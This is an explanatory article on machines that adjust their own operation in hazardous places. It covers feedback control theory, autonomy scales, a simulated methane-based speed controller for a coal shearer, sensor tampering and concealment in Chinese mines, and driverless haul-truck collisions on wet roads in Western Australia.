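# Machines that adjust their own operation in dangerous places: the case for and against acting without human intervention

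## What it means for a machine to adjust itself, and the argument over letting it

A self-adjusting machine changes its own speed, route or control settings while it runs, without a person directing each change. An everyday example is cruise control in a car. The driver sets a speed, and a controller opens the throttle when the car slows on a climb and eases it again past the crest. Chrysler introduced the device on a 1958 model, and hardly anyone now thinks of it as a machine acting by itself. Engineers have since put machines that work on the same principle, and on much more elaborate ones, into mines, nuclear plants, deep water and space. A wrong adjustment there can destroy the machine or kill someone, and a person may be unable to correct it. People disagree, on both ethical and engineering grounds, about whether machines should adjust themselves in such places.

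### Feedback, setpoint and gain

Cruise control works by feedback. The controller repeatedly measures a result, compares it with the value it should have, called the setpoint (here 100 km/h), and corrects the difference. Feedback long predates electronics. On steam engines of the 1780s, a governor made of two weights spun with the shaft. As the engine sped up, the weights swung outward and closed the throttle through a linkage. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2006) introduces the subject with this governor, the household thermostat and cruise control.

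The crudest feedback rule is on-off control, which for a car would mean full throttle below the setpoint and none above it. This overreacts. A tiny change in speed swings the throttle across its whole range, and the speed then oscillates around the setpoint. Proportional control makes the correction depend on the size of the error:

$$u = k(r - y)$$

Here *r* is the setpoint, *y* the measured speed, *u* the throttle opening and *k* the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. If the gain is 5% of throttle for each km/h of shortfall, and a hill needs 30% throttle, the car will settle at 94 km/h, because it takes a shortfall of 6 km/h to produce 30% throttle. Doubling the gain halves the shortfall to 3 km/h.

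Because an engine takes time to respond, a controller with a high gain keeps adding power for too long, overshoots the target speed, and then cuts back too hard. The speed can oscillate or even run away. A microphone turned up too high howls for a similar reason. So instead of raising the gain further, designers often add a term that accumulates past errors, which removes the shortfall left once the speed settles, and sometimes another that extrapolates the error a little way ahead.

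Setpoint and gain are both parameters, numbers that govern how a machine behaves. Feedback also has a weakness that no choice of parameters removes. The controller responds to the measured speed, even when it differs from the true speed. If the speedometer reads 10 km/h low, cruise control set to 100 km/h will hold the car at 110.

### Three grades of self-adjustment

The car just described adjusts its throttle constantly, but the rule it follows never changes. Altering a setting, such as speed, by a fixed rule is the most modest grade of self-adjustment. *Viewpoint* (2018), an article on AI and labour, describes a scale of mechanisation with twenty levels. A machine that changes speed, position or direction according to a measurement signal is at level 12, some way above a remote-controlled power tool and four levels below a machine that corrects its performance while operating.

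A fixed rule can be complex. In 2005 the California Institute of Technology entered a driverless van called Alice in a desert race sponsored by the US government. Its software merged readings from cameras and laser scanners into a map of the terrain, used it to map how fast the van could go at each point, then planned a path and steered along it. Alice drove itself more than 500 kilometres in tests in the Mojave Desert, at times above 50 km/h. Yet Åström and Murray report that the team did a good deal of tuning by hand during those tests, so people chose the numbers that the software used to set the van's speed.

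In adaptive control, the machine changes some of its own gains while running. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The motivation came from aircraft. A gain that suits dense air at low speed can be quite wrong for thin air at high speed, so constant gains may limit an aircraft to a small part of the conditions it could otherwise fly in. The remedy was to add an outer loop, which measures how well the inner loop is flying the aircraft and retunes it. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a simpler example, a wiring machine whose spool changes in inertia as it runs. Control theorists took decades to work out when such schemes stay stable.

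Even so, adaptive control keeps the form of the controller fixed. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) explains that adaptive control assumes some controller of that form would work whatever the machine meets, so the machine has only to find the right numbers. To find them, the controller has to disturb an aircraft or a boiler slightly and see how it now responds. In a dangerous place that disturbance is itself a hazard, so the controller should keep it as small as possible, even though it needs the disturbance to learn. The control theorist Feldbaum described this tension in 1960 under the name of dual control.

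The most far-reaching grade of self-adjustment is learning from data, where the machine acquires behaviour that nobody programmed. Leite and colleagues describe controllers that add rules as data arrive and can start with no knowledge of the process. They call it risky to let such a controller start from scratch on anything unstable or safety-critical. They say a conservative fallback controller should run the process while the new one learns, and the learner should stay within conditions already known to be safe, with firm limits on its outputs. New rules should go through simulation or human review before they take effect.

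One reason for this caution is that some machines learn by making mistakes. In reinforcement learning a machine tries alternatives and keeps what works. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), observes that such a machine cannot learn without making errors, so they no longer count as defects. In his example, the sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there, and have to unlearn this afterwards. Such mistakes are tolerable in a lift, but a single one may destroy a machine in a tunnel full of gas.

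### Who is watching

How much a machine can change about itself is separate from how much people are involved in its operation. A person may approve each action before the machine takes it. A person may instead supervise, which means watching the machine and being able to intervene without approving each action, though someone who only watches can lose track of the situation. People may also be absent, meaning that nobody can affect what the machine does when it matters. Cruise control and a thermostat both follow fixed rules, but a driver supervises cruise control and can brake, while nobody supervises a thermostat in an empty house.

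Older descriptions tend to put all of this on a single scale. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their arms. Its ten levels run from the human making every decision to the computer making every decision. For cars, the usual scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, with cruise control at Level 1. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) presents it alongside a scale for spacecraft that runs from "manual" to "autonomous thinking spacecraft". For software agents, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts five levels named after the human's role, from the operator, who directs everything, to the observer, who can only monitor.

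Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking machines on a single ladder of automation because it wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. This seems right for machines within a person's reach. For example, adding cruise control makes a car more automated, but the driver can still brake at any time. The approach helps less where a person could not intervene in time.

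Definitions of "autonomous" vary as much as the scales do. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reserve the word for systems that make their own decisions, with limited human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. They class a factory robot in tightly controlled surroundings as automated. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, a report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, use a definition that requires only that a decision be made and carried out without full, direct human control. Cruise control does not meet the first definition but arguably meets the second. Asking what a machine can change and who can stop it is usually more informative than asking whether it is autonomous.

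### Why nobody may be able to step in

Sometimes a machine has to act on its own because a human's order would arrive too late. Mars is roughly 55 to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. If an operator sees a hole in a picture from a Mars vehicle and orders it to stop, the order arrives about 6 to 44 minutes after the vehicle sent the picture. Even at 5 centimetres a second, the vehicle will have travelled between 18 and 132 metres by then.

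Underwater, the main difficulty is sending enough data. Seawater absorbs most radio within a short distance, so vehicles communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes about 11 seconds to travel 17 kilometres. That delay would be tolerable on its own, since an operator on the ship could reply within half a minute. But an acoustic link carries very little data, nowhere near enough for live video over that distance, so the operator has almost no information to act on.

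A link can also fail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the signal may drop out, so the drone has to be able to retrace its path and land without help. Some nearby hazards also develop faster than a person can react. A driver needs about a second to notice something and begin to brake, and in that time a truck at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

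Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, justify autonomy in places where direct human control is infeasible, such as the deep sea, and for events too fast or too complex for a human to handle, such as collision avoidance between unmanned aircraft. They add that autonomous systems can be much cheaper than manned ones. Cost should be treated as a separate motive, because an owner who could post a supervisor but would rather save the wages cannot claim that signal delay rules out human control.

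### The argument for

The case for letting machines adjust themselves in dangerous places runs as follows.

1. Nobody should send people into serious danger where a substitute exists.
2. Machines can do the work.
3. Conditions change too fast, or too far away, for people to direct the machines.
4. So machines should do the work, and should adjust themselves while doing it.

The first premise is moral and the next two are factual. Few people reject the moral premise outright, but they dispute which jobs are dangerous and who gets to decide. Roboticists have long justified their machines with the phrase "dull, dirty, and dangerous". In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 publications from 1980 to 2024 that use the phrase. Only 25 of them (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a specific job. Drawing on occupational safety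 statistics, Nakajima and colleagues define dangerous work as work that results in injury or risk of harm. But by some estimates, official databases miss up to 70% of injuries at work. The statistics can also mislead about small occupations. A few deaths among elephant trainers would make theirs look like the deadliest job, although in most years none of them dies at work. Nakajima and colleagues also want workers' own views to count, because people value things in a job besides the wage. None of this refutes the moral premise, but it means that someone has to establish the danger job by job.

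In some places the moral premise does not apply. A rover on Mars spares nobody any danger, since nobody would otherwise be there. The case for sending it rests on the value of the exploration.

Machines can do the work to varying degrees, and demonstrations tend to make them look more capable than they are. One project that Farrell and colleagues review concerns a spacecraft arm that grasps debris in orbit. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. Hardware limits affected some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

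The argument depends more than it seems to on the premise about speed and distance. Without that premise, it supports only a machine that someone drives by remote control from a safe room. Even with it, the argument doesn't settle which grade of self-adjustment is needed. A fixed rule that halts a machine when a reading crosses a threshold can act as fast as anything the machine could learn. To justify a machine that retunes itself or learns, a defender also has to argue that conditions vary too much for any rule written beforehand. Leahy and colleagues make a similar claim, that autonomous systems are needed where nobody can predict the circumstances and there are too many variations to program a response to each.

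### The argument against

The opposing case has more premises, and one of them usually goes unspoken.

1. Designers cannot foresee all the conditions a machine will meet.
2. Bad sensor data can mislead both the machine's action and its own safety check.
3. A machine that changes itself is no longer the machine its engineers tested.
4. Where nobody can intervene, errors go uncorrected, and nobody clearly answers for them.
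5. People often remain nearby.
6. Nobody should impose on others a danger that no one could properly check and no one will answer for.
7. So machines should not adjust themselves in dangerous places unless a person can step in.

The unspoken premise, the sixth, is moral. The others are factual, except that who answers for an error is partly a moral question and partly a legal one.

The claim about foresight starts from the same fact the defender has just used, that dangerous places are unpredictable. Leahy and colleagues treat unpredictability as the reason for having autonomous systems, but also as an obstacle to verification, the process of checking that a system meets its requirements. Engineers often verify a machine against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they do not know about. So the more a place needs a machine that can cope with surprises, the less anyone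 can show beforehand that the machine will cope. This is probably the hardest disagreement to resolve, because either side would weaken its own case by denying that these places are unpredictable.

An alarm set to sound at 105 km/h will stay silent at 110 if it relies on the speedometer that reads 10 km/h low. The natural solution is a separate safety system with its own sensors, and the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues report called for tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent. Independence helps the safety system detect faults, but a supervisor also has to decide how to respond. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can register that a vehicle's brakes have weakened but cannot by itself settle whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions.

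The complaint that a machine is no longer the one its engineers tested applies most strongly to machines that learn. A machine with a fixed rule changes only through wear. An adaptive controller changes its numbers, but within a structure that engineers can analyse in advance. Leahy and colleagues accept that learning can weaken or invalidate the original verification. They suggest that a learning machine might track whether its verification still holds and alert its users, or even rerun its own tests, but they note that someone would have to verify the part that does this. Relying on a track record is also difficult. If the requirement is less than one accident per million hours, one machine would have to run continuously for 114 years to accumulate a million hours, all before anyone has shown it to be safe. The record is also harder to interpret if the machine keeps changing.

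Matthias compares two Mars vehicles to examine who is responsible for a machine's errors. A technician on Earth drives the first by remote control, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, because visibility was poor and the signal was delayed. The second vehicle learns from its own video images which terrain is easy to cross, and it also falls into a hole. Its operator gave no command, and its programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle based the fatal choice on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does, and that society must either do without learning machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with what he calls a responsibility gap.

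The comparison can also count against Matthias, because nobody is to blame for the remote-controlled loss either, and by his own account society bears the losses from such accidents. If learning machines differ, it is because somebody chose to build and deploy a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, and that person is responsible for the choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Philosophers still disagree about whether the responsibility gap is real. The workshop took a more practical approach, listing liability for failures among the unsolved problems and saying that operators should be responsible for their use of AI.

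A machine that keeps its operator out of danger may still endanger other people nearby. One of the workshop's cases was a wheeled robot that patrols a railway line looking for landslips. It must stay out of operational areas and cope with trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage more effectively. The mine drone that keeps an inspector out of a tunnel could, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion there.

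A person can hold both moral premises, one protecting the worker whom the machine replaces and the other protecting whoever is near the machine. They conflict only where sparing the worker puts people near the machine at risk. Most of the disagreement is therefore about facts, which vary greatly from place to place. On Mars, the communication delay is beyond dispute and there are no bystanders to hurt. On the haul road of an open mine, a supervisor can be within radio range, and other people are driving on the same road.

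## A coal cutter that slows down when methane rises

Longwall mining takes coal from a long, straight wall called the face. A machine known as a shearer travels back and forth along the face, and on each pass its rotating drums cut away a strip of coal a little under a metre deep. The coal falls onto a conveyor. Hydraulic supports hold up the roof above the machine and its crew. After each pass, the supports move forward and the roof behind them collapses. Miners call the collapsed area the goaf.

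Coal seams contain methane, which explodes if it makes up roughly 5 to 15% of the air and something ignites it. A coal cutter's drum can throw a hot enough spark when it hits hard rock. Mines drain some of the gas through boreholes and dilute the rest with air from large fans. Most countries also require mines to cut power when methane passes a limit well below 5%.

The faster the shearer moves, the more gas it releases. Pressure holds methane in tiny pores in the coal, and the gas escapes when the drum opens a fresh surface or breaks the coal into small pieces. Doubling the speed exposes twice as much coal each minute, but the fans still deliver the same amount of air, so methane makes up a larger share of it. The new face and the broken coal on the conveyor keep giving off gas after the shearer stops, and the goaf leaks gas whether or not the shearer is cutting. Slowing the shearer therefore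 reduces the gas but can't stop it. Crews in gassy mines already adjust the speed by hand, watching the methane readings as they cut.

### A simulated day on longwall 841A

Dziurzyński, Krach and colleagues (2020), in *Numerical Simulation of Shearer Operation in a Longwall District*, asked whether a controller could do this job. Manufacturers had already automated shearers to maximise output, but the researchers thought this had not helped to manage methane. They simulated longwall 841A at the Bielszowice mine in Poland, a face 130 metres long and 2.9 metres high, more than 700 metres underground. The mine's designers expected about 40 cubic metres of methane a minute and planned to drain 42% of it. The remaining 23 cubic metres would make up about 1.6% of the 1,426 cubic metres of air leaving the face each minute. Because of the gas, the designers limited output to 2,600 tonnes a day.

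The simulated control system worked as follows.

1. A virtual methane meter took readings where the air leaves the face.
2. The controller compared each reading with a setpoint of 1.5% methane.
3. It multiplied the error by a proportional gain of 600. To this it added a derivative term, which responds to how fast methane is changing, with a gain of 1,200.
4. The sum determined the speed of the shearer, which started at 2 metres a minute.
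5. If the reading passed 2.0%, the meter cut the power to the machinery on the face, whatever the controller was doing.

The derivative term matters because the methane reading lags behind the cutting. Judging by the airflow and the size of the passage, air takes about a minute to travel the length of the face, and coal already cut keeps releasing gas. A controller that reacted only to the error would slow the shearer too late. The derivative term starts to slow it while methane is still rising. The integral gain, which corrects for accumulated past errors, was zero, so methane could settle somewhat away from 1.5%, as the car on the hill settled below its set speed. All the gains stayed fixed, so this is the most modest grade of self-adjustment.

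Dziurzyński and colleagues simulated one working day of three six-hour shifts, with and without the controller. Without it, the shearer cut at a constant 2 metres a minute, lost power whenever methane passed 2.0%, and restarted once the air had cleared. It produced 2,683 tonnes. With the controller, the shearer slowed down early enough to keep methane under the limit and produced 3,062 tonnes, about 14% more, because the stoppages had wasted more time than slower cutting did. Methane per tonne of coal fell by 7.8%. Total methane must still have risen by about 5%, since the shearer cut more coal, but the risk of explosion depends on the gas's concentration.

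The 14% probably overstates what a real mine would gain. The comparison is with a shearer that never slows down, but Dziurzyński and colleagues note that real shearers already vary their speed according to methane levels and other factors. They also give two methane levels at which the power comes back on, 1.8% in their list of settings and 1.5% in their account of the results. If the uncontrolled shearer had to wait for methane to fall to 1.5%, it stood idle for longer, which makes the controller look better. Both runs also exceeded the design limit of 2,600 tonnes a day, which planners had set because of the gas, so a mine could use the extra coal only if its planners raised that limit.

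All of these results came from simulations. The team had compared its model of gas flow with recordings from Bielszowice and another Polish mine, but the recordings could not show how a shearer would behave under the new controller. The team thought it too risky to test solutions in a potentially explosive atmosphere, and said that tests in real conditions might follow once the simulations gave satisfactory results. They did not settle which controller gains would suit a particular mine or where the methane sensors should go.

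### Why the machine needs both a speed rule and a power cut

Dziurzyński and colleagues give their gains without units, so an invented rule shows more easily how the two protections fit together. Suppose that above the setpoint the shearer follows

$$v = 2.0 - 4\,(c - 1.5)$$

where *v* is its speed in metres a minute and *c* is methane in per cent. At 1.7% methane the shearer slows to 1.2 metres a minute, at 1.9% to 0.4, and at 2.0% it stops.

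The power cut at 2.0% methane is a hard limit, meaning a threshold that the machine cannot change. By then the rule has already stopped the shearer from moving along the face, but the motors in the shearer and conveyors are still live. Cutting the power removes these possible sources of ignition.

The hard limit also protects against a bad rule. Suppose someone halves the gain, from 4 to 2, to get more coal:

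| Methane | Speed with gain 4 (m/min) | Speed with gain 2 (m/min) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 | on |
| 1.7% | 1.2 | 1.6 | on |
| 1.9% | 0.4 | 1.2 | on |
| 2.0% | 0 | 1.0 | off |

With the lower gain, the rule alone would not stop the shearer until methane reached 2.5%. The power still goes off at 2.0%, because the rule does not affect that limit. If the controller could also tune the limit, this protection would be gone. A controller that learned to maximise tonnage would tend to raise the limit, since every stoppage reduces output.

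A mine could also rely on the power cut alone, as in the simulated day without speed control, but that reduces output. When frequent alarms keep stopping production, some workers may also cover or interfere with sensors, according to Tong Mingquan, a technology manager at a Chinese mining company whom Yang and Zhu (2026) cite in *Weak safety may have led to mine blast*. A speed rule that makes alarms rare should reduce the temptation.

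### When the sensor reads low

In the simulation, one meter feeds both the speed controller and the power cut, so a single fault can defeat both. If the meter reads half a percentage point low, the controller will hold methane at 2.0% instead of its 1.5% target, and the power will stay on until methane reaches 2.5%. If dust blocks the meter and its reading freezes at 1.2%, the shearer will run at full speed and the power will never go off. A meter that reads high is safer but stops the work needlessly.

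The position of the meter is a compromise. The US mine-safety research agency NIOSH tested positions on a continuous miner, a different kind of coal-cutting machine. Its *Mining Fires and Explosions* explains that monitors closest to the coal face would probably be damaged, while those furthest away would not be accurate enough.

People can also make a sensor read low on purpose. *Blinded Gas Sensors, Fabricated Reports* (Beijing Daily website, 2026) describes a state television investigation of the Yangjiazhai mine in Guizhou, south-west China. One night in May 2026, methane at a coal face there reached 1.75%. Chinese rules treat 1% as over the limit, but only one of the area's four sensors raised the alarm. On the duty manager's instructions, staff had put one sensor under the outlet of a compressed-air pipe, where it read close to zero, and had moved two others. When the remaining sensor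 went off, they disconnected it. An official from the mine-safety regulator said the motive was money, because an accurate reading would have forced the mine to stop production and evacuate.

Under the invented rule, a shearer in air with 1.75% methane would slow to 1 metre a minute. If its meter were in a stream of compressed air, it would run at the full 2 metres a minute, and the power would stay on even if methane rose past 2.0%. A derivative term would not help, because it would speed the shearer up when the methane reading suddenly fell. A slower shearer would also not have dealt with all of the gas at Yangjiazhai, because part of it came out with water from an old, flooded cavity that the miners had broken into. When gas comes from somewhere other than the cutting, the mine has to rely on the power cut and on getting people out.

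If the power cut had its own sensor, dust or wear on the other sensor wouldn't affect it. Some nuclear engineers go further by building the whole safety monitor separately. But extra sensors are less effective against a manager who can order staff to move them all. Honest staff may also have bad instruments. The same investigation describes an unlicensed testing firm that issued more than 10,000 fake reports on gas detectors and other instruments between 2021 and 2023. Its customers included 37 of the 101 working coal mines in the city of Liupanshui, where Yangjiazhai is.

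Checking whether a reading is plausible looks more promising. Yu Hao, the regulator's official who described the case, said that methane normally falls slowly after a peak, but the reading from the sensor under the air pipe had dropped straight to zero. Software could treat such a drop as a fault and cut the power. It would have to do this without relying on a person to notice the drop, because the two government inspectors assigned to Yangjiazhai missed it.

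### Automation in Chinese coal mines

China had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines by the end of 2025, with more than 65% of the country's coal production capacity, and over 4,000 driverless trucks in open-pit mines, according to industry figures cited in Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). But under Guizhou's rules for rating intelligent mines (2024), an underground mine can earn the lowest grade with automated production at just one coal face or one tunnelling face, if it also has certain supporting systems. The 65% figure therefore does not measure how much coal self-adjusting machines cut. In a draft notice, the Xinjiang regional government complains that key systems are immature and work poorly together, and warns companies against projects that exist only to impress inspectors.

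Some coal faces run largely on their own. *Construction and Application of Intelligent Working Face in Guotun Coal Mine* describes one in Shandong province where the shearer did 89.3% of its cutting automatically and people intervened remotely when necessary. In *Key Technologies for Intelligent Mining of Thin Coal Seams*, Song, Zhao and Cao (2024) describe a face where staff on the surface planned the cutting and the machines underground carried it out. The number of workers at the face during production fell from three to none, while output rose from 12 cuts a day to 14.

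That is good evidence that machines can do the work, but weaker evidence that they need to adjust themselves, because they were carrying out a plan that people had made on the surface. Wang, Li and Si (2025) review more ambitious methods in *Research progress and development trends in adaptive cutting technology for shearers*. In memory cutting, a shearer uses records of earlier passes to guide its path. Other methods map the seam ahead, tell coal from rock or adjust the shearer's operating parameters automatically. Wang and colleagues conclude that complex geology and harsh conditions still limit how well existing technology adapts, and that cost is also a problem.

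Neither the Guotun result nor the thin-seam result establishes whether a shearer can safely set its speed from a methane reading. If the controller fails during production at an empty face, nobody is beside the shearer to be burned, but an explosion can still send toxic gas to people elsewhere in the mine.

### The explosion at Liushenyu

At 7:29 pm on 22 May 2026, gas exploded in the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi, a province that produces almost a third of China's coal. By 7 June, 82 people were dead, two were missing and 128 were injured (Global Times, 2026, *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation*). Chen and Woo, reporting for Reuters, called it China's deadliest mining accident since 2009.

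China's cabinet, the State Council, appointed an investigation team, which first met on 27 May, according to *State Council Sets Up Liushenyu Investigation Team* (The Beijing News, 2026). Most of what emerged early on concerned concealment. *Another Shanxi Official Investigated over Mine Disaster* (Phoenix News, 2026) reprinted an inquiry by the state news agency Xinhua, which found that the company had two sets of maps and two monitoring systems. The company hid working areas from inspectors behind false doors made of wire mesh and woven sacks, sprayed with concrete to look like rock. Authorities had fined the mine for a hidden coal face in 2025, but the illegal work continued.

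A board at the entrance listed 124 people underground on the day of the explosion, but there were 247. Yang and Zhu report that 103 of them carried no positioning card. Nobody monitored the hidden areas for regulators, and the company allegedly altered gas and positioning data. Rescuers lost time because the tunnels did not match the maps. In July, ABC News (2026) reported in *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* that the head of the national mine-safety agency's Shanxi bureau was under investigation.

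These early findings do not establish where the gas built up, what ignited it or how the mine controlled its shearers, so the explosion is not evidence for or against machines that adjust themselves. It does show how dangerous the work is, which supports the moral case for taking people out of it. It also shows how little a speed controller could do in a mine like this one, where the company allegedly falsified gas data and left whole working areas off the official maps.

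On 10 August China's economic planning commission and its energy regulator published a development plan for the coal industry. Zhang (2026) reports in *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* that the plan calls for robots to take over hazardous posts, with particular attention to disaster-prone mines and those that have had major accidents. It also calls for breakthroughs in "autonomous decision-making and intelligent control". Robots could keep many miners out of danger, but a company that hides a coal face from inspectors is unlikely to put officially approved robots there.

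A later notice from the national mine-safety agency, described in *Moving Mine Safety toward Prevention* (Legal Daily, 2026), deals with concealment more directly. Every mine entrance must have at least two cameras, each in view of the other, to monitor who goes in and out, and software must count the people. If the count differs from the positioning system's by more than ten, an alarm goes off. Mines must also meter their coal output and electricity use so that regulators can compare the figures. Ding Linlin, a ventilation official at another Shanxi mine, told Yang and Zhu that even one extra working face noticeably changes how much electricity, air and water a mine uses. Hiding the electricity use of a whole coal face is much harder than moving a methane sensor, which a manager can have done in minutes.

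## Driverless mine trucks on a wet road

Open-pit mines move ore and waste rock in haul trucks that can weigh 400 tonnes. The trucks run day and night between the excavators, the crusher and the waste dumps, and many now do so without a driver. According to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), surface mines had 5,684 autonomous trucks in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. That count includes trucks that are ready for driverless work but not yet doing it. The figure for China is also lower than the more than 4,000 that Xinhua reported for the end of 2025. Even so, the number of autonomous trucks has clearly grown, since the whole world had only 1,070 in 2022.

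Driverless mine trucks, like the methane-controlled shearer, change their speed by fixed rules. The shearer had a meter for the hazard it was meant to avoid, but driverless trucks in Western Australia have repeatedly had incidents because they could not detect that a road was slippery.

### How a driverless haul truck finds its way

Surveyors and planners build a digital map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps, which they must update because the roads move as the pit grows. Software gives each truck a destination and a lane on this map. The truck calculates its position from satellite signals, steers along the lane and keeps to the speed limit for each stretch of road.

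To keep the trucks apart, the software gives each one sole use of the stretch of road ahead of it. Graders, water carts and light vehicles still have drivers and share some of these roads. Each carries equipment that broadcasts its position and a screen that shows where the trucks are about to go. The software sets a safety zone around each of these vehicles, and a truck stops if its path would cross one. Laser scanners and other sensors on the truck check for obstacles that are not on the map. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines a mine where the trucks could detect objects but could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle.

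People in a control room, at the mine or in a distant city, assign the work, deal with trucks that get stuck and can lower the speed limits. A truck that loses its radio link stops, because standing still is supposed to be its safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm.

The truck controls its own steering, throttle and brakes within limits that people set. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) sets out this division in a code of practice from the state's mine-safety regulator, then called the Department of Mines and Petroleum. Under the code, mines should prevent unauthorised changes to settings and record authorised ones. A driverless operation should also be at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be, even when communications fail. The code is not binding in itself, and a mine may use another equally safe method, but courts can take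 the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard.

### The collision at Jimblebar

Jimblebar is an iron-ore mine in the Pilbara, a hot, dry region in the north of Western Australia. In November 2017 it became the first mine where BHP, the world's largest mining company, used only driverless haul trucks. On 16 March 2019 heavy rain fell, and at about 11 pm two of the trucks collided. No one was working nearby, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* on the news site Mining.com.

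Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mine safety, gave the fullest account to the trade magazine ATN. As a fast-moving weather system crossed the mine, an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. At impact, the unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. BHP had a procedure for restricting the trucks' speed but told the regulator it had not applied it, because the weather had changed suddenly. According to Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara*, the company said the rain had damaged the road surface, and it restarted operations within hours. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring BHP to have adequate controls in place while the investigation continued.

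Nobody was on board the trucks at Jimblebar to correct them, but people were still responsible for the part of the job that went wrong. Pascoe and colleagues explain that driverless trucks could not detect a wet road and relied on staff to set speed zones. The trucks drove at the speed the software allowed, and nobody lowered the limit in time. Chaplyn also stressed that control-room operators must make sound decisions and that someone has to verify local conditions.

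Rain was also foreseeable. The 2015 code already listed sliding and skidding among the risks of driverless mining. But as Mining Technology pointed out after the collision, it had no specific advice on heavy rain, only a general remark about stopping work in bad weather. In February 2020, after rain at an open pit in the state, another driverless truck ran into the back of one on a ramp.

It is possible, and perhaps probable, that an alert and experienced driver would have noticed the state of the road and slowed down, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety and health. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also say that nobody knows whether driverless trucks slide more often than manned ones. Manned trucks do slide. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable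 Incidents* (2025) for one week of September 2025 lists a driverless truck that veered into the opposite lane on a wet road and two other haul trucks that slid, one of which stopped near a loaded truck. The summary does not label those two as driverless.

### How far a truck slides

A simple calculation shows why someone, or something, has to lower the speed when the road gets wet. A truck of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². On a level road, tyres with friction coefficient *μ* can slow it with a force of at most *μmg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The truck stops when this force, acting over a distance *d*, has used up all the kinetic energy:

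$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The mass cancels, so an empty truck and a full one stop in the same distance, provided their brakes are strong enough. Suppose *μ* is 0.6 on a dry road and 0.2 on a wet one. These values are illustrative and do not come from Jimblebar. At 50 km/h, the truck stops in about 16 metres on the dry road and 49 on the wet one. To stop within 16 metres on the wet road, it would have to slow to about 29 km/h.

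Slopes make this much worse, because gravity pulls the truck downhill while the tyres try to hold it back. On a slope of angle *θ* the distance becomes

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)}$$

| Road | Speed | Dry (*μ* = 0.6) | Wet (*μ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 km/h | 16 m | 49 m |
| Level | 29 km/h | 5 m | 16 m |
| 7° downhill | 50 km/h | 21 m | 128 m |
| 7° downhill | 20 km/h | 3 m | 21 m |

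A limit of 29 km/h would therefore be far too high on the ramp, where the truck would have to slow to about 20 km/h to stop as quickly as it does in the dry. If *μ* fell below about 0.12, it could not stop on that slope at all. The formulas also leave out the distance the truck covers before the brakes take hold. They can't be used to reconstruct the Jimblebar collision, because the published speeds are those at impact, not when the slide began.

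Braking harder does not help once the tyres have reached the limit of their grip, and on a bend it can take away the grip needed for steering, because tyres use the same grip to slow a truck and to turn it. In July 2017 an unloaded driverless truck was going down a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. Someone had overwatered the ramp (mines spray their roads to keep dust down). Medium braking slowed the truck to 9 km/h while it was still in its lane. When it then drifted out, the software applied critical braking, and the truck slid until it stopped against a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of a haul road. This took nine seconds in all. The engineers who analysed the data concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

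Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, suggest that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response. Pascoe and colleagues describe other triggers for the same problem. Trucks that lost their network connection stopped at once, which often carried them out of their lanes. In the early days, trucks also braked abruptly from 60 km/h when they reached a 20 km/h zone. A sudden stop may be dangerous on a wet road even if it would be safe on a dry one, so the truck has to slow down before it reaches the slippery stretch.

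### Could the truck judge the road for itself?

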